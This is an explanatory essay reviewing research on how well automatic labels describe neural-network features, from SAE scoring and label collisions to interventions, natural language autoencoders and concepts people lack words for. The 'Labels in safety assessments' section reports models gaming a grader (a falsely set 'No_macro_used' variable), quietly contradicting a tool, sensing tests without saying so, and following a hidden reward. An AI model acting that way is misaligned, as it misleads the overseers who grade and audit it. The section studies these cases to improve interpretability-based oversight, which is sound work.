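The ICC can also be low when the scores have little noise, if the labels all score about the same. If every label scored between 0.88 and 0.92, for example, even slight noise would give a low ICC. The scores would still be precise enough to judge whether the labels were good, but not to rank them reliably.

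The same choices can obscure differences between SAEs. On Pythia, the random choice of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7 per cent. The study used one judge, one layer of each model and at most 267 features per condition, so its percentages are approximate. It also measured only whether scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score can still be wrong.

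Label scores can be stable for an SAE as a whole even when they are unstable for individual features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and ran its label test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, and it varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would be larger than expected from chance alone. This score is an average over many features, and van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages were fairly steady. If individual scores vary by 0.1 from run to run, the average of 1,000 of them varies by only about 0.003.

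Even the average is of limited use for choosing between SAEs. Chanin trained four close variants of one design, the kind researchers usually compare when they try to improve an SAE, with three seeds each. The differences in label scores between variants were no clearer than those between seeds and between stages of training. Chanin checked some of SAEBench's other tests against artificial data with known features, but could not check the label test this way because the artificial data contain no text to describe.

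Two of those other tests did worse. Both measure the effect of removing selected features, and at some settings their scores fell the longer an SAE had trained. The most reliable test measured how well one or a few features identify a known property of a text, such as its language. It used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version.

The best way to choose examples for the labeller also depends on the material. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, adapted the detection test to networks that represent images. For artificial faces, labels based on images that strongly activated a feature predicted its activity on new images better than labels based on a wider range. For slides of human tissue, the most strongly activating images gave the worst labels of any range they tried. The researchers suspect that outliers are the cause, since a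 feature for pale staining may be most active on an empty slide.

### One label for many features

A label can predict its feature's activity well without uniquely identifying that feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted shared labels in a published collection of 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features.

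The loss can be measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one of *N* features takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features share the label *a*, a reader who knows the label still has to choose among $n_a$ of them, so the average label supplies

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits. For the 722 features, *I* is 6.65 out of a possible 9.50. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

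Simulation, detection and fuzzing each compare a label with the activity of one feature at a time, so their scores don't reflect whether several features share a label. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a chain of features for a single stock phrase about warranties. The label "legal language" might earn a similar score for every feature in the chain, and no score would be lower because the other features had the same label.

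McCann proposes testing each feature's label against other features that are often active on the same text. For each pair, a researcher collects passages that activate only one of the two features. A judge given the first feature's label should rate the passages that activate that feature as the better match. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. The label "legal language" would probably fail this test for the warranty features, but a label that specified the exact word and its place in the phrase might pass.

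McCann also suggests dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, which is too harsh. The "plural nouns" features come from two different models and many layers, and several layers of a network may well represent the same property. If so, the label is accurate for all of them, and a longer label that told them apart might only describe chance details of each feature's examples. However, some of the experts' notes record real differences that the short labels leave out, such as activity mainly in scientific or algebraic text.

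The 82 per cent figure is probably not typical of SAE features. The most common labels in the collection mostly concern the number of nouns and verbs, so the features were unusually alike. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide at least as often, but did not test any.

It matters little that several features share a label if the reader only wants a rough idea of what a feature responds to, but someone who wants to remove "the plural noun feature" from one of these models may have to choose among dozens of candidates.

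### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

A correct label can still get a low score. Meissen and colleagues ran their detection test on face attributes whose correct names they knew, using directions they had found by training a classifier. The correct names had an F1 of only 88.2 per cent, because the directions did not match the attributes perfectly. Labels that GPT-4.1 wrote from randomly selected images scored 85.2 per cent, nearly as high as the correct names.

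Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for telling bad labels from bad features. It shows experts a feature's activating examples, labels from three language models and three prediction scores for each label. The experts then put the feature into one of five categories:

| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix |
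| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone |
| Noisy activation | The feature's examples have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily |

Better labelling can fix missed syntax and missed context. The other two problems are faults of the SAE, so better labels can't fix them. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". Each label looked right on its own, and the expert noticed the fault only when comparing the two features.

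Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Each labelled 138 to 168 cases by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. All three concluded that 43 to 47 per cent of the features were noisy.

Prediction scores alone were poor at identifying noisy features. Kim and colleagues compared the experts with an automatic procedure that sorted features by fixed cut-offs. The procedure identified only 10 per cent of the noisy features and classified 58 per cent of them as well explained, partly because its cut-off for a good label was an average score of 0.35, below the roughly 0.5 that guessing gives on each test. The experts found 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy features but recognised fewer of the well-explained ones than the automatic procedure did.

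Across all five categories, the automatic procedure had an average F1 of 0.36, and the three experts had 0.37 to 0.41. Combining the experts' judgements raised it to 0.62, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because it used only the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Each individual's score therefore included many guesses by the classifier, while the combined score included none. One author, with help from a language model, also decided which answers were correct, so the scores measure agreement with that author's judgement rather than accuracy.

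Calling a feature "noisy" is also risky because, as Cammarata said of "polysemantic", the word may mean only that nobody has found the pattern yet. One expert saw the suggested label "missing", found few examples that fitted it, and marked the labels as needing revision. The expert later looked again, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", and decided that the label had been right. This expert had read the suggested labels before the examples. Kim and colleagues recommend the opposite order, so that people aren't influenced by the labels when they look for a pattern. Another expert wanted to type in new sentences to see whether they activated the feature, but the tool did not allow this.

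## Whether a label says what a feature does

A feature that is active on contracts might make a language model write more like a lawyer, make it advise the reader to consult a lawyer, or have almost no effect. The label "legal language" could predict the feature's activity equally well in all three cases. To find out what the feature does, researchers change it inside the model and observe the effect on the output. These interventions can switch the feature off, make it stronger or weaker, or give it the value it had on a different input.

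A label is faithful if it describes what the feature does in the model, not only something that accompanies it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the word differently, counting a claim as faithful if it is true of the model's activations and grounded in them, even if it doesn't describe what the model goes on to compute.

A label based on activity works well for some features. The blog post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* contrasts a "Dallas" feature, which is active on the word "Dallas", with a "say a capital" feature, which is active just before the name of a capital city and is named for what the model is about to write. A labeller who looked only at the preceding text might never find the second label.

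### Removing trees from generated images

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested labels both ways on a GAN trained to generate photographs of churches. They found the units for trees by checking which units were active in the areas that a vision program had marked as trees. Tinaz and colleagues later labelled the features of a diffusion model in much the same way.

Bau and colleagues then set the tree units to zero and generated the same images again. The trees vanished, and the generator filled the gaps with what might have been behind them. Turning the units on elsewhere in an image added trees there. To measure the effect, they subtracted the average area of tree with the units off from the average area with the units forced on. If trees covered 20 per cent of the image with the units on and 4 per cent with them off, the effect would be 16 percentage points.

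The effect also depended on the rest of the image. Turning on the units for doors could add a door to a building's wall, but not to the sky. In generated conference rooms, switching off units removed people and curtains much more completely than tables and chairs. A unit can therefore be labeled "chair" because of where it is active, even though the generator can still produce chairs without it.

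### From Texas to California

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the "rabbit" couplet, ran a similar test on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or first represented Texas and then found its capital. The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contribute to which others, and found a "Texas" feature that became active before the answer.

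The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had linked Dallas directly to Austin, without using the Texas feature, the swap should have made little difference. The label "Texas" implied that the swap would change the answer to California's capital, so the experiment could have shown that the label was wrong.

The result is also consistent with a weaker reading, in which the California feature promotes "Sacramento" directly, without any later step that turns a state into its capital. Making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city would help test this, because a feature that stands for the state should then lead to "Los Angeles".

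A more general limit is that these features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, not to Haiku 3.5 itself. The transcoder is a second network that researchers trained to imitate the model using parts that are easier to read. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test, so the readable parts of the substitute may match nothing in the original. They accept that the Texas test reduces this problem, because the original model answered "Sacramento", but they don't think it removes it. They also note that each graph took a lot of human work, which makes the method hard to apply to a model with millions of features.

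In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B rather than through the substitute's features. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, and picked out 23 whose labels seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model, which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. But the six groups include fewer than a tenth of the neurons that contributed strongly.

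Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activity by a chosen factor and checked the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the top answer in ways that fitted their labels, but changing the "state" group's activity left the top answer the same. That group's labels may correctly describe when its neurons are active, but this test gives no evidence that the neurons have the matching effect. They could still have affected the probabilities of the answers, but not enough to change the top one.

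One neuron in the "say a capital" group has the label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Another team's software had written 20 candidate labels and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. By varying this neuron alone, Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions about state capitals. The label describes where the neuron is active but omits the most useful fact about it, that it helps the model get from a state to its capital.

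Researchers also call a set of units faithful if it can do the model's work without the rest. Let *m* be how strongly the model prefers the right word, such as "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues compare the whole model *M*, a chosen set of neurons *C* with every other neuron fixed at its average, and a baseline ∅ with all of them fixed:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

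If the three values were 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the chosen neurons and 0 for the baseline, faithfulness would be 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect faithfulness score on choosing singular or plural verbs. Calculating faithfulness doesn't require labels, so a set of neurons can be faithful even if its labels are wrong.

### Weak support for GPT-4's neuron labels

Arora and colleagues chose neurons they already knew were important to the answer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons in the project by Bills and colleagues. It treated each label as a claim that the neuron carries a certain piece of information. For instance, if a neuron carries the year mentioned in a sentence, copying its value from a sentence about 1994 into one about 2003 should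 move the model's output towards the earlier date.

Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and the interventions produced little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects the labels implied. Some labels may still have named the right property, because a layer of that model has 6,400 neurons, and if many of them encode the year, changing one may do very little. But the labels would have been almost useless to someone who wanted to control the model.

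### Labels based on effects and on weights

One response is to build the label from the feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplified a feature and listed the tokens that became more likely. They also tried using the feature's direction to calculate which tokens it should promote, which takes less compute. Labels based on these lists described the feature's effect on the output better than labels based on activating examples. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall, as one would expect if the text that activates a feature can differ from the text it promotes.

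Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and use no text at all. An SAE feature has one direction *e* that determines when it is active and another direction *d* that it adds to the model's activations. The language model has a vector $E_t$ for reading each token *t* and a vector $U_t$ for predicting it. Liu and Deng calculate two scores for every token:

$$\text{input}_t = e \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = \mathrm{norm}(d)\cdot U_t$$

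Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before it predicts a token. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely. The top output tokens of one feature in Gemma 2 9B include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

The two lists can differ greatly. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features had a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none had a coherent group of output tokens. This reversed later in the model, and in the final layer more than half of the features had a coherent output group. A labeller who looked only at input tokens, or only at output tokens, in every layer would miss many of these groups.

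Liu and Deng also checked the output scores by switching features off. In each layer, they took 100 features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, and paired each with a feature that was active in the same place but had no such group. Switching off the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

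These differences are very large, but part of the result follows from the set-up. The researchers chose features whose directions line up with certain tokens, then measured those same tokens on the text that activated each feature most strongly. The experiment mainly confirms that later layers don't cancel the features' effect on those tokens. It doesn't show how much a feature matters in ordinary text, where its activation is usually weaker.

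Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models had a coherent output group. The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but many features can't be described by a short list of words. Some of these may work by changing which earlier words the next layer uses.

### Natural language autoencoders

All these methods label one feature at a time. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes everything in a model's activations at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

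An NLA consists of two altered copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector *h* in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector *ĥ*. The verbaliser's reward is higher the closer the two vectors are:

$$r = -\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

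For each vector, the verbaliser writes several texts, and training makes texts like the more successful ones more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time to turn the texts into better vectors. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with that of always guessing the average vector $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

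If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward does not require the text to be readable or true, and in some early runs it became garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to that style. An NLA's familiar English therefore comes partly from another model's guesses about what such a description should look like. The text does not seem to be a secret code, though, since paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

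### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on the same couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the text. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, Δ. They then added this difference to the model's activations at the end of the line:

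$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The constant α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the lines most often ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense. Replacing the activations outright with the vector from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

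Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may have just promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name any particular answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did.

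Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captures what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that, because the added vector carries the content of the edit, the model may react to it as it would to a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the activations affect the choice, but not that the model's state before the edit should be called a "belief".

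### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to the reward. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to work from. The second part describes what the state does. If someone replaced that part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector. A false description that moved the vector very little would score almost as well as a true one, but an intervention could distinguish them.

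Most descriptions could still be true even if the objection holds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an NLA's text harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the trend was noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing. False claims on a related subject also helped more than false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the reward favours descriptions close to the right subject, whether or not they are true.

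*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that supports them. It compares an NLA trained in the usual way with one first trained on summaries that Claude had been told to make false. After training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both NLAs' texts. It rated 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims implausible. The share of the first NLA's claims that it rated plausible fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent as training improved reconstruction.

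The false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of why they still produced good reconstructions. An NLA trained to describe only the end of each passage still reached an FVE of 0.67. Apparently, a few true details can support a good reconstruction even when the rest of the text is wrong.

The same researchers found that training does remove some kinds of useless material. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's texts within the first eighth of training. It took up space and could not help the reconstructor because it was the same for every vector. A false claim that varies with the input can help, so training is less likely to remove it.

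Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. But only 64 per cent of that NLA's claims about a text's theme and 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who developed the method independently. Descriptions from his autoencoder identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. He concluded that the cycle of describing and reconstructing activations worked, not that the descriptions were good.

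Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read NLA texts for their themes and to confirm any conclusion by other means. They also advise giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which they found were more often true. The advice is sensible for anyone looking for ideas to test, but Šekrst and Geld object that it helps least with hidden aims and deception, where an independent test may not exist.

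### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, whereas using the same rewards and penalties throughout training had made the explanations vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the reward so that an explanation has to fit a range of possible activations rather than a single one. They report that false claims then increase less during training.

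Neither change directly rewards a correct account of what the model is doing. Bazzani and Mossing have a test that comes closer. They gave the model Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then read the NLA's text and decided whether the mark had influenced the model.

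Scores on this test rose early in training, but neither further training nor the new methods improved them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the conversation alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If that holds more widely, interventions will still be needed even if the texts become more accurate.

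NLAs can nevertheless bring out information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It did better with the NLA's texts than with the original documents for almost every wording of the question. This shows that the information was available in the model or the NLA, but not that the model used it.

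*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a tool that would describe the change between an earlier layer and a later one, instead of the activations at a single layer. This would come closer to describing what the model does, but a good reconstruction of the change would still leave doubt about whether the description was true.

### Labels in safety assessments

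Companies already use such descriptions when they decide how safe a model is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell an example from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA's text described reasoning about a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it, though nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

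The script independently shows that the model broke the instruction and that the variable was false. That is enough to make the behaviour a concern, but it doesn't show why the model did it. The model might have written the line to deceive a grader, or it might have begun by restating the instruction and then failed to follow it. The published account relies mainly on the NLA to support the deception explanation. The experiment with rewards for even numbers offers some indirect support, but it used a different model in an artificial setting, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

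Another finding, from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, has better support. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model read the question. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

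Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested without saying so. They checked 50 tokens in each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's texts referred to testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned testing. The rate of these references fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

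These checks show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this signal need not be a belief about being tested. A feature for artificial-sounding prompts, or for the format of exam questions, could respond the same way. The distinction matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it, while one that only detects an odd style of writing might not.

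Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less careful than the paper and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally will treat a reassuring text as proof of innocence. A result for Opus 4.6 shows why that would be a mistake. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA detected this less often than a simple reading of the transcripts did. Even for tokens right next to the model's statement, the NLA produced texts that did not mention it.

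Šekrst and Geld want auditors to report what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and to mark the supposed function as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They suggest editing the doubtful clause and steering the model with the difference, as in the "mouse" experiment. This takes little effort, but the model may be responding to whatever the edit put in, a weakness they found in the experiment with rewards. For the Mythos Preview script, auditors could also rerun the task with and without any sign that someone will grade it, and count how often the false variable appears.

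## Features for which people have no word

A model may use distinctions that people do not draw and have no words for. If so, some labels will name the nearest human concept instead of the model's. For instance, a feature might respond to a pattern that only partly overlaps with smiling, and be labelled "smile" because there is no word for the pattern itself. Even an unbiased labeller with unlimited examples would have this problem, because they would still have to use existing words.

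### Image patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that networks draw distinctions people have no word for comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives a different answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the alterations change real patterns in the images. These patterns predict the right category very well in ordinary photographs, but they are brittle, and people cannot make sense of them.

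In one experiment, researchers altered pictures until a classifier gave a particular wrong answer, then labelled each picture with that answer, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The training labels looked wrong to people, so the new classifier must have learned from something that people do not notice.

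Later work disputes how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many belong to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary patterns, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network's weights instead of using such patterns.

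The result of the experiment with the mislabelled pictures still holds. But if the 2021 suggestion is right, people already have words for some of what the classifier learned and don't notice it at that scale. These studies also concern classifiers, so they show only that a generative model could have such features.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben examines whether networks learn human concepts. He relies on the roles that people widely agree concepts play, leaving aside what concepts ultimately are, so that researchers can form hypotheses that evidence could refute. He concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence suggests they don't store human concepts in individual units.

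The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded humanlike play. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations. This is a reason not to assume that a network's concepts will be unfamiliar to people, though it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

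### Whether good models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if their designs and training data differ. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If human concepts also reflect that reality, more capable models should have fewer features that people cannot name.

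Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same inputs and measuring how many of each input's nearest neighbours in activation space are the same in both. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 photographs, chance would give about 0.01. Alternatively, researchers can use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

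*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected such scores with a null model. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the tendency of larger models to have higher CKA scores largely disappeared after the correction, but they still shared more neighbours. Larger models agreed more on which inputs were close together, but not on how close they were.

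The correction itself is disputed. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for this selection can remove the trend in CKA, so they consider it an open question whether models converge on more than local neighbourhoods.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mostly in the layers that process the input. They were most similar on hard problems, where they reasoned badly. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612, so training seems to have made the models less similar. But CKA is the measure under dispute, so I would not rely much on the exact gap.

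*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that the evidence that models converge is overwhelming, but that researchers have not agreed on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem. Two models might agree perfectly because both represent "horse or cow on a dark night", so their agreement would not show that either represents horses.

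Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, so classifiers apparently share some of the patterns that people miss. If different models learn the same features, labellers might be able to reuse a good label from one model in the next, but people might still have no word for a given feature.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. They cite a move that surprised expert players, the 37th in the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. But a program can outplay people by calculating more or by combining familiar ideas in new ways, so superhuman play alone does not show that it has new concepts.

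### Coining words for machine concepts

People can invent words when existing ones don't fit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful word would be precise enough to be informative but general enough to apply in many situations.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim hope that new words will reduce confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked sentiment in text reasonably well. They would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with *M* for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Readers would still need experiments to find out what the difference is.

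When a feature has no word, people can combine the words they have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, but think a long description would be too cumbersome to use, as if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. Sometimes a short description is available and labellers have missed it. For example, Cammarata's advice to describe neurons without lists of nouns led to the description "V shape".

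Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested coined words on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding. The token appeared in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each request came with one answer that showed the intended concept and an ordinary answer that did not, and training made the model favour the first. For each of seven concepts, they trained on 700 questions, with three samples of each, and tested the word on 100 new questions.

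They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers the new word closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{training score} - \text{normal score}}$$

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, so Gemma's answers with it averaged about two sentences.

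The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check its reply, they put the reply into the request in place of the word and measured the effect again. Some of the results were:

| Concept | New word | Gemma's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
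| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma followed the word for frequent use of "like" almost perfectly but described its meaning badly. The phrase "use the word 'like' a lot" describes the concept well, so English was not the obstacle. When a model or a person fails to put a concept into words, they may just have described it poorly.

A description can also score well without being accurate. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers, often with missing words. The training answers were not garbled, but garbled answers usually count as wrong, so this description could still score well.

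The oddest result was that Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the "single sentence" token. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The name may go too far, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be short. But the case shows that a model can use a familiar English word in a way readers would not expect from its dictionary definition.

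These experiments are good evidence that people can teach a model a new word, but weaker evidence about concepts that people lack, because the researchers chose the seven concepts and could already describe them in English. A harder concept was "answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable". Coined words gave some control over this concept, while examples in the prompt generally failed, but someone could use such a word successfully without knowing what the answers had in common.

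### Teaching chess concepts without labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people concepts that only the machine had. AlphaZero plays chess and is not a generative model, but they looked for concepts as directions in its activations, much as others do in language models.

AlphaZero looks ahead through possible continuations of a position. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and searched for a direction *v* that was at least as active throughout the preferred one:

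$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the worse continuation. Among the directions that met this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimizing this sum sets most entries to zero.

The researchers then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

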